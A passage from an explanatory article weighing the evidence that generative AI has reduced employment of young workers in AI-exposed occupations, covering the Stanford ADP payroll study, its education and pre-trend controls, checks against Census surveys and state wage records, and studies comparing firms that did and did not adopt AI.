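The researchers took each occupation's share of college graduates from the 2017 American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. They sorted occupations into fifths by that share and added the fifths to the long-difference regression, as they did with interest-rate sensitivity. Generative AI cannot have affected these controls, because they date from 2017. But the shares measure education by occupation rather than by worker, so a 23-year-old without a degree counts as doing graduate work if most of her colleagues have degrees.

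These are the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5 relative to quintile 1, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| College share | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| College share, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for education removes about half of the gap in the 2018 panel and about 70% in the 2021 panel. Adding interest rates and remote work to the regression then changes little. Of the four estimates with controls, only the estimate of −9.1 points is significant at the 10% level, and none is significant at the usual 5% level.

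The estimates of −9.1 and −5.9 are statistically insignificant, but they don't rule out a gap. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of 1 for the first, and from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 9 for the second. Both ranges include zero as well as the original estimates.

The estimates became so imprecise because more exposed occupations also tend to employ more graduates. No occupation in quintile 1 has a college share above 35%, so there is no graduate job with very low exposure to compare with accounting. The regression has to rely on exposed jobs with few graduates, such as bank tellers, or make the comparison in steps. It can compare accountants with schoolteachers, who are in quintile 3, and then truck drivers, also in quintile 3, with freight movers in quintile 1. Adding the two differences gives the right answer only if exposure has the same effect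 at every level of education.

The size of the reduction also depends on which group serves as the baseline. Subtracting the published estimate for quintile 3 from the one for quintile 5 gives the gap between the most exposed occupations and those in the middle:

| Quintile 5 relative to quintile 3 | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | −16.6 | −19.3 |
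| College share | −14.0 | −15.5 |
| College share, interest rates and remote work | −13.6 | −13.8 |

In the comparison with quintile 3, the education control removes only a sixth to a fifth of the gap. The control mostly affects quintile 1, which grew more slowly than quintiles 2 and 3 when the regression compares occupations with similar college shares. Quintile 1 is also by far the smallest group. The researchers do not report standard errors for the comparison with quintile 3, so its precision is unknown. But education accounts for most of the gap only when the comparison is with the least exposed jobs.

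### Confounder or channel

Whether the education control belongs in the regression depends on why jobs with many graduates lost young workers. There are two possibilities, which can be drawn as arrows from cause to effect:

- **Education as a confounder:** high AI exposure ← graduate work → fewer young workers
- **Education as a channel:** AI → less need for what colleges teach → fewer young workers in graduate jobs

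In the first case, graduate jobs happen to score high for AI exposure, but something other than AI reduced hiring in them. One possible cause is the pandemic's damage to schooling. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 15 to 19 when schools closed in March 2020, while those aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were about 19 to 23. The later group lost more time in school. If employers noticed, the gap would have widened over the period, as it did.

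Weak demand for graduates is another possible explanation for the fall. The St. Louis Fed reports that recent graduates face longer job searches and higher unemployment. However, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that, at every level of education, employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers. Graduates are therefore not the only young people in difficulty, though this comparison does not separate jobs that are more exposed to AI from those that are less exposed.

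If a high college share indicates that an occupation relies on codified knowledge, controlling for it removes part of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to measure. They think AI replaces codified knowledge most easily, and the control limits the comparison to occupations that rely on it to a similar degree.

Employment figures alone cannot distinguish a decline caused by AI from one caused by an unrelated slump in demand for graduates. In one hypothetical economy, AI takes over work that graduates used to do, and every graduate occupation loses 10% of its young workers. In another, nobody uses AI, but a slump in demand for graduates causes the same losses. The payroll records would be identical, and so would the results of any regression run on them. Controlling for education would remove the whole decline in both economies, which would be correct only in the second.

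Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the estimates with and without the control for college share as a range, from about 9 to 18 points in the 2018 panel. They prefer the larger figure if college share mostly reflects work that AI can automate, and the smaller one if it mostly reflects separate shocks to educated workers. This is a reasonable way to present the uncertainty, but AI's effect could fall outside the range. If something else also hurt exposed occupations more than others with the same level of education, even 9 points would be too high.

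### Jobs with many and few graduates

The researchers also looked separately at occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree and those where fewer than 30% do.

In occupations with many graduates, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made little difference. A general slump in graduate hiring would produce this pattern, but so would AI if it could do much of the work in all of these occupations. None of them is in quintile 1, and so few are in quintile 2 that the researchers merged it with quintile 3, which leaves little contrast in exposure.

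In occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers rose overall, but it fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. A shortage of jobs for graduates cannot easily explain a gap between more exposed workers, such as receptionists, and less exposed ones, such as cleaners. Worse schooling is not a natural explanation either, unless receptionists need what schools teach much more than cleaners do. These results support the researchers' conclusion that worse education cannot fully account for their findings. However, a long decline in clerical work that began with older software could still produce the same pattern.

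In jobs with few graduates, the gap also extends to workers up to age 30, or up to age 40 in the November 2025 version. The researchers suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

The employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is clearest among jobs that require little formal education. This does not fit well with the Stanford study's explanation of why employment fell for beginners. If AI mainly replaces knowledge from formal education, exposure should matter most in jobs that require a lot of it.

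### Why an earlier trend matters

Comparing employment before and after ChatGPT's release assumes that, without AI, exposed and less exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate from November 2022 on. Researchers can check this only indirectly, by seeing whether the two groups grew at the same rate beforehand. A difference in their earlier growth is called a pre-trend.

Suppose remote work had caused employment in exposed jobs to fall behind employment in other jobs by 4 points a year since 2020. If nothing else changed, the gap would have grown by another 14 points between November 2022 and June 2026. A researcher who measured only from November 2022 would find a 14-point gap and might attribute all of it to AI.

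To check for such a trend, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran an event study on firms present since 2018, comparing young workers in quintiles 5 and 1 month by month. The gap moved a great deal before ChatGPT:

| Period | Employment in quintile 5 relative to quintile 1 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 to mid-2020 | Up about 13 points |
| Mid-2020 to November 2022 | Down about 13 points, to roughly the 2018–2019 level |
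| November 2022 to June 2026 | Down about another 17 points |

The total fall from the peak is about 30 points, and 13 of those only undid the rise during the pandemic. (The researchers also put the fall since November 2022 at roughly 18 points. The difference is small enough to be rounding.)

The researchers describe the rise as a boom in exposed occupations relative to the others, but it peaked in mid-2020, during the lockdowns, which suggests that it came from job losses in the comparison group. Much of the fall from then until 2022 may therefore have been manual and service jobs coming back.

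### The evidence of Frank and colleagues

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that the trouble began before ChatGPT. Three of its five authors are also affiliated with Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, so this is partly a disagreement among colleagues. The paper first appeared in January 2026 and was revised in October to respond to the latest Stanford results.

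#### Unemployment claims

Their first source is monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupation groups, they divided the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed. The result, which they call unemployment risk, approximates a worker's chance of being on benefits in a given month. They then averaged the Eloundou exposure scores within each group. The averages range from 0.069 for construction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

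Unemployment risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations. This advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, shrank sharply from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterwards.

An earlier kind of AI is unlikely to have caused the early rise. GitHub's Copilot, which completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but Frank and colleagues found the same rise among office, legal and engineering staff, who had little use for it.

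They also tested whether the change followed interest rates. When they left rates out of their regression, exposed occupations seemed to have done much worse after ChatGPT's release. But once they let exposed occupations respond differently to the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, the effect of the release was no longer significant.

This supports the interest-rate explanation only weakly. The rate is a single national series that was near zero during the pandemic and high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, so it will tend to correlate with anything that differed between those two periods, including the end of lockdowns.

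The unemployment records also provide little information about the beginners in the Stanford study. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses many recent graduates, who often do not qualify for benefits. They add that overall unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release was close to its pre-pandemic level, so part of the rise from early 2022 was a return to normal after an unusually good period.

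#### Recent graduates

To cover beginners, Frank and colleagues used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs, where one of them works. For each graduating class, they calculated its share of newly started jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI and compared this with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

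If the class of 2022 took 10% of all jobs started in a month but only 8% of the exposed ones, its job gap was −20.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths and took more than their share of exposed jobs in the first months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse than earlier classes at the same stage, both before and after ChatGPT's release. In the least exposed tenth of occupations, the classes did not differ in this way. Because these graduates were entering the labor market, their outcomes are stronger evidence of a pre-ChatGPT trend in entry-level hiring than unemployment claims are.

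Recent classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, and that pattern was, if anything, clearer than the shortfall in exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues conclude that the job market weakened for new graduates in general. They argue that this would also explain why the Stanford estimate shrinks when the researchers control for education.

When Frank and colleagues gave every class the same 12 months, 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs found them faster than their classmates found other jobs, as in earlier years. In the full sample, this pattern reversed for the classes of 2023 and 2024, which seemed to show a sharper change. But the job records end in December 2024, so these classes had less time to appear in the data.

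#### What graduates had studied

Frank and colleagues used their third source, 3 million course syllabi, to examine whether AI affects graduates' job prospects through their education. If AI has replaced what colleges teach, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can help with should have fared worse after ChatGPT's release. Instead, these graduates found their first jobs slightly sooner and earned slightly more.

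The effects are tiny, at 0.024 standard deviations for the length of the job search and 0.007 for pay. The syllabi end in 2017, and students choose their own courses. The regression also compares graduates within the same field and university, so it cannot show whether overall demand for graduates has fallen. The result is weak evidence against the idea that AI has made a college education less valuable.

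Another result from the same regressions fits the AI explanation better. Before ChatGPT, graduates who entered more exposed occupations earned more, and afterwards this premium was about 70% smaller. But Revelio estimates these salaries with a model, and the Stanford researchers saw no obvious link between exposure and young hires' actual base pay.

### Would a reversal have stopped?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT and say this is one reason not to read their results as causal. But they argue that if the decline had only reversed the pandemic rise, it should have stopped when the gap returned to its old level in late 2022. Instead it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling.

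This is a good argument against the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal, because manual and service workers can regain their lost jobs only once.

A reversal could overshoot if firms hired too many young office workers in 2021 and those workers kept their jobs as they aged, leaving fewer openings for new graduates. In that case, employment in exposed jobs should have grown unusually fast among people in their late twenties, but in the 2018 panel it fell slightly relative to the least exposed jobs.

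The reply is weaker against a lasting trend that began before ChatGPT, because such a trend would also have carried the gap past its old level. The researchers' rounded figures are consistent with such a trend. The gap fell by about 13 points in the nearly two and a half years before November 2022, and by about 17 points in the more than three and a half years after it. Both declines average roughly 5 points a year, so the decline did not speed up on average after ChatGPT came out. The recovery of manual jobs may have caused the earlier decline and AI the later one, but a single cause could also explain both.

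The lack of a sudden change does not rule out AI as a cause. Frank and colleagues point out that language models improved gradually and that employers may act on what they expect AI to do, so no single date separates the periods before and after AI. An effect that built up slowly from 2023 would leave no jump in November 2022. But it would be hard to distinguish from any other slow change, and AI can hardly explain a decline that was under way in 2021.

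Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that lasting changes affecting young workers are a more likely cause of the continued decline than the business cycle. They name AI, remote work and the pandemic's disruption of schooling as possible causes.

### How the wording changed

The researchers described the earlier years very differently in the introduction to the August 2025 version. They wrote that AI exposure "did not meaningfully predict" young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, even when unemployment surged during the pandemic. They also wrote that worse education during the pandemic did not drive their results.

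They kept both claims in the introduction to the November 2025 version, although the body did not fully support them. In the body, they acknowledged that growth had been slower in the most exposed quintile from around 2020, and that exposure made little difference in occupations with many graduates. By August 2026, the abstract mentioned both problems.

One piece of evidence from November still supports the researchers. When they ranked occupations by how people use Claude instead of by the Eloundou score, employment in the most exposed groups grew at about the same rate as in the others until generative AI arrived, then diverged. If that result holds up, the pre-trend may come partly from the choice of exposure score. However, the comparison relies on charts. An event study using the Claude rankings would show how large an earlier trend the charts could have missed.

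## Whether other data sources show the same pattern

ADP's clients are not typical American employers, so the gap among their workers could differ from the national gap. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison of quintiles 5 and 1 with the American Community Survey, the large annual household survey that also supplied their college shares. It samples the whole population, including people at small firms, start-ups and employers that use other payroll companies. Because its results are published with a delay, the 2024 survey was the newest available for the August 2026 revision, and the check covers only 2022 to 2024. The researchers averaged ADP's monthly counts to match the annual survey data.

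In the survey, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in quintile 5 than in quintile 1 over those two years. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13.2 points, which is calculated differently from the 13% headline figure. The plausible range for the survey is from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, which includes no gap but excludes one as large as ADP's.

The survey also includes soldiers, the self-employed, unpaid family workers and part-timers, whom the ADP sample leaves out. This doesn't explain the difference, because the survey's gap stayed between 1.9 and 2.4 points when the researchers removed these groups one after another.

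### Where the two sources agree and disagree

The researchers then compared the two sources by sector, using only full-time employees in the survey. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative number means that young employment grew less in quintile 5 than in quintile 1:

| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, survey (plausible range) | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
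| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing industries | 20% | 23% | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −8.0 |

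In professional, information and financial services, the gap between quintiles 1 and 5 is nearly the same in the survey and ADP. Employment of young workers in quintile 5 fell by 8% in the survey and 6% in ADP, while their employment in quintile 1 grew by more than 10% in both. The range of uncertainty is wide, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, the survey is good outside support for the Stanford result in these white-collar sectors, where worries about AI's effect on beginners are greatest.

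The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, mainly for the least exposed workers (quintile 1). Employment of young workers in that quintile fell by 12% in the survey but grew by 15% in the ADP data. In the most exposed quintile (quintile 5), it grew by 13% in the survey and 7% in the ADP data.

ADP's larger share of white-collar workers explains little of the overall difference. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by its own employment shares gives an average of 12.6 points, and weighting them by the survey's shares gives 10.9. This calculation is rough because the mix of exposed and less exposed jobs varies by sector, but it suggests that most of the difference arises within sectors. In all five, the ADP gap is more negative than the survey's.

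### The survey's new weights

Some of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents, and sets the weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It substantially revised those estimates for 2024, mainly because it had a better method for estimating net international migration.

The revision had the largest effect on people who are not the householder (the person in whose name the household owns or rents its home). Among young workers, 73% of those in quintile 1 are not householders, compared with 62% in quintile 5, and average weights fell further in quintile 1.

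The effect is visible in the numbers for full-time employees. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of young respondents in quintile 1 rose by 4.2%, but the number of workers they represented rose by only 0.1%, so their average weight fell by about 4%. In quintile 5, the number of respondents fell by 0.1% and the number of workers by 1.8%, so their average weight fell by less than 2%. Some of the apparent weakness in quintile 1 therefore comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents.

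Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap of 4.2 points instead of 1.9 when they use raw counts of respondents. This reduces the unexplained difference between the survey and ADP from 11.2 points to 8.9, or by about a fifth. In education, health and public administration, the gap in favor of exposed workers shrinks from 24.5 points to 11.2 with raw counts.

Raw counts also change when the Census Bureau interviews more households or when some groups become less willing to answer, and the researchers give no margin of error for them. The Stanford measure is a change in totals, but the Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across these years instead.

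The researchers conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to the ADP sample but that its direction is consistent. The evidence for the claim about size is strong. The claim about direction holds for the white-collar sectors, but across all sectors the survey's gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because jobs moved from ADP's clients to other firms, where the survey still counts them. The ADP gap has since grown to about 20 points, but the survey ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether the same happened in the rest of the country.

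### What the monthly household survey can detect

The Current Population Survey comes out within weeks, but it covers perhaps 1,000 young workers in each exposure group a month, so each count has a standard error of about 3%. The gap in employment growth between two groups depends on four such counts, one for each group at each of two dates, so it has a standard error of about 6 points and a margin of error of about 12. A researcher therefore could not reliably tell a gap of 2 points from one of 13.

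Pooling several months helps, but less than one would expect from the number of interviews, because the survey interviews the same households more than once. The samples for single occupations are far smaller still, and no month includes more than 63 young customer service representatives.

When Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco (2026) used this survey to check the Stanford result, they nevertheless found slight signs of the same pattern. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they report some correlation across occupations between AI exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. They infer that AI has had only a slight effect on the national unemployment rate.

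#### Why unemployment can stay low while jobs disappear

Many users of the survey look at unemployment instead of headcount, and the two can move quite differently. Suppose 1,000 young people are in the labor force, with 500 in exposed jobs, 450 in other jobs and 50 unemployed. Exposed employment falls by 60. Of the 60 people who would have held those jobs, 30 take less exposed ones, 20 go to graduate school and 10 are unemployed and looking for work.

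Employment in the exposed group has fallen by 12%. It is about 17% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other group, which has grown from 450 to 480. But the unemployment rate has risen only from 5% to 6.1%, and in a small survey, a rise of that size could easily be mistaken for random variation.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is evidence against widespread job losses from AI, but the Stanford study doesn't find such losses either. The unemployment figures are a limited test of the study's result because they cover workers of all ages and miss graduates who have never had a job.

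The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues that AI is probably not causing the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group make a similar argument but use a better measure. They point out that people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and that young adults without degrees have recently given up more than others, so the unemployment rate makes the job market for non-graduates look better than it is.

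Ozimek and Goldschlag therefore use the employment rate, the share of everyone aged 22 to 25 who has a job. It has fallen for both graduates and non-graduates, and slightly more for non-graduates. Leaving out people who are still in school hardly changes the result. They conclude that the main puzzle is why young people in general, rather than graduates in particular, are falling behind.

They acknowledge that AI can replace some less skilled work, but consider such jobs too few to matter much. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed 22-to-25-year-olds between 2018 and 2021, and data entry workers 0.2%. The Stanford study's exposed group is far broader and includes receptionists, bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers, few of whom need a degree. A comparison by education also misses indirect effects. A reader commented under their post that a graduate who cannot find an office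 job may take one that would have gone to somebody without a degree. Both groups would then suffer even if AI had replaced only graduate work.

#### Recent graduates in summer 2026

The most recent evidence from the survey is in Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, published in September 2026. They study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer enrolled. They focus on June to August, when new graduates look for work and unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to be detected.

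Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the same months in the previous four years and found no spike in unemployment. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. Including what they call the "sidelined unemployed", people who want a job but are not actively searching, raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. When they allowed the 2026 change to vary by occupation, they found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better than the AI one.

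These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the gap in the Stanford study, because most of that gap had opened by July 2025. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four years before it, so their baseline includes much of the Stanford decline. They chose this baseline because researchers disagree about when AI use became widespread and because the pandemic distorted earlier years.

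### Government records of hiring

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker avoids the problem of small samples by using wage records that employers have to file with state agencies every quarter. The agencies pass the records on to the Census Bureau. The bureau links workers to employers by Social Security number and takes some personal details from Social Security records, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). The data arrive four to six months late and include each worker's industry but not occupation.

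Tucker therefore ranks combinations of industry and state, such as banking in Ohio, by AI exposure. After regression adjustments, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries. The fall was mainly due to reduced hiring. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries also slowed slightly. A few sectors make up most of the top fifth, but Tucker finds that young workers' employment and hiring fell with exposure in most sectors of the economy.

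This is the best evidence that the Stanford pattern extends beyond ADP's clients. If young people had merely moved from ADP's clients to other employers in the same industry and state, Tucker's data would show no decline. However, the 12% measures a different gap from the Stanford study's, because it compares industries instead of occupations and covers a slightly different age group.

Measuring exposure by industry also blurs the comparison. A bank's cleaners and analysts count as equally exposed, so the records cannot show which of them the bank stopped hiring. To separate the effect of AI from an industry-wide slump, Tucker also uses a triple difference, which compares young with older workers, in more and less exposed industries, before and after ChatGPT's release. With this method, Tucker finds that some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, but that new jobs for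 young workers, and hires to replace people who left, fell abruptly when ChatGPT came out.

An abrupt fall looks like a clear sign of an AI effect, but it is also puzzling because employers had had so little time to start using chatbots. Firms may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to improve, or something else may have hurt young people's employment in exposed industries at the end of 2022.

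Studies from other countries suggest a similar pattern, with varying certainty. Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, summarizing their working paper in ProMarket, report little evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs, but they found slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in AI-exposed occupations where young women are concentrated. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Facius and Iacono found a similar tendency in Norwegian data going back to 2015, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant.

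### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

If AI is causing the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI. The Stanford researchers cannot check this because ADP's records do not identify the firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger made the comparison with American résumés. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used Danish government records, and Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, used companies' payments to AI vendors. The first study found a fall in junior employment, the second no change and the third a rise:

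| | What counts as adopting AI | Who counts as junior | Junior employment at adopters, relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising a job for someone to build generative AI into the firm's work | People in positions that Revelio Labs classes as junior | Down about 9% after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | Early-career workers | No detectable change by December 2024 |
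| Kharazian and colleagues | Paying AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row | People in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels | Up 12% over two years at heavy spenders, no detectable change at others |

#### Firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger searched nearly 200 million job postings for AI terms, then used a language model to check whether each match was for a job that involved bringing generative AI into the firm. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised at least one such job. These firms made up 3.7% of the sample but had about 16% of the jobs.

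From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall behind in early 2023, while senior employment continued its earlier, faster growth. The result was again about 9% when the researchers compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and controlled for shocks that affected juniors across an industry. They also found that adopters became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. This is unusually direct evidence that the content of junior jobs changed.

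The main weakness is that firms choose whether to recruit AI specialists. A company that decides to restructure might advertise for a specialist and cut its graduate intake at the same time, without one causing the other. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether junior employment at adopters responds differently to interest-rate surprises and found no evidence that it does, but they cannot test for every such difference. Their measure also places some firms whose employees use AI without a specialist in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimate too small.

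The decline across all adopters began in early 2023, before many of them had advertised such a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected to automate the work soon. If this were the main cause, late adopters should have cut back before advertising. But when Hosseini and Lichtinger lined firms up by the date of their first advertisement, they found no significant decline in the preceding eight quarters. The decline began about two quarters after the advertisement and reached 8% after eight quarters. However, the date of an advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm started using AI, so the two results may not conflict.

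#### Danish workplaces

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers directly whether they used AI. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of everyone's jobs, hours and earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the Stanford pattern in Denmark too, with early-career employment falling in occupations exposed to AI. But employers that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the fall. Compared with other workplaces, these employers had no unusual change in employment, hiring or departures, even among early-career workers. The same was true where employers provided their own chatbots and training. Humlum and Vestergaard describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even modest changes.

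Of the three studies, this one is the most serious challenge to the AI explanation, because it reproduces the decline but finds no link to AI adoption. However, it compares workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't, and about 40% of workers in the second group had used chatbots on the job anyway. Encouragement roughly doubled that share. The two groups would also show similar declines if employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. The records end in December 2024, so they miss the period when the ADP gap most clearly exceeded its pandemic-era swings.

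#### Companies that pay for AI

Kharazian and colleagues used records from Ramp, which processes company card payments and bills, and matched 21,559 of its customers to Revelio's workforce data. They divided adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months. The top third counted as heavy spenders and averaged about $34 a month, compared with about $3 for the others.

The 12% rise in entry-level employment comes from very small companies. The 1,664 heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, about 10 of them entry-level, or roughly 16,000 entry-level workers in all. The 3,969 lighter spenders had roughly 400,000, most of the entry-level workers at adopting firms. The study found no detectable change in entry-level employment at the lighter spenders, with an estimated fall of 1.7% and a plausible range from about −5% to +2%.

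The rise at heavy spenders is also hard to attribute to AI. These companies were already growing quickly, and a start-up that has just raised money may hire people and buy software in the same months. Kharazian and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing early heavy spenders with companies that became heavy spenders later. Yet entry-level employment already differed significantly between the two groups in 2 of the 11 months they checked before adoption. Total employment was also about 32% higher than in the comparison group 18 months after adoption, which would be a very large effect for spending of $34 per employee a month.

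The entry-level estimate also has a technical weakness, because the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms. Chen and Roth criticized this method, and their criticism matters here because companies this small will often have few or no entry-level staff. All three authors work for Ramp or Revelio, which supplied the data.

#### Why the results conflict

Hosseini and Lichtinger measured staff with Revelio's data, as did Kharazian and colleagues, so the opposite results probably come from their choice of firms and comparison groups. The firms that advertised for AI specialists were large, while the heavy spenders were small. Kharazian and colleagues compared early adopters with later ones. If both groups had cut junior hiring from 2023 because they expected AI to improve, the cuts would cancel out in that comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison with all other firms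 would include those cuts, but also the effects of anything else that set technology-minded employers apart.

Even a perfect comparison of firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would not measure AI's effect on the total number of entry-level jobs in the country. Suppose each group employs 100 juniors, and five move from the adopters to the other firms. The adopters now employ 95 and the others 105, a gap of almost 10%, but the total is still 200.
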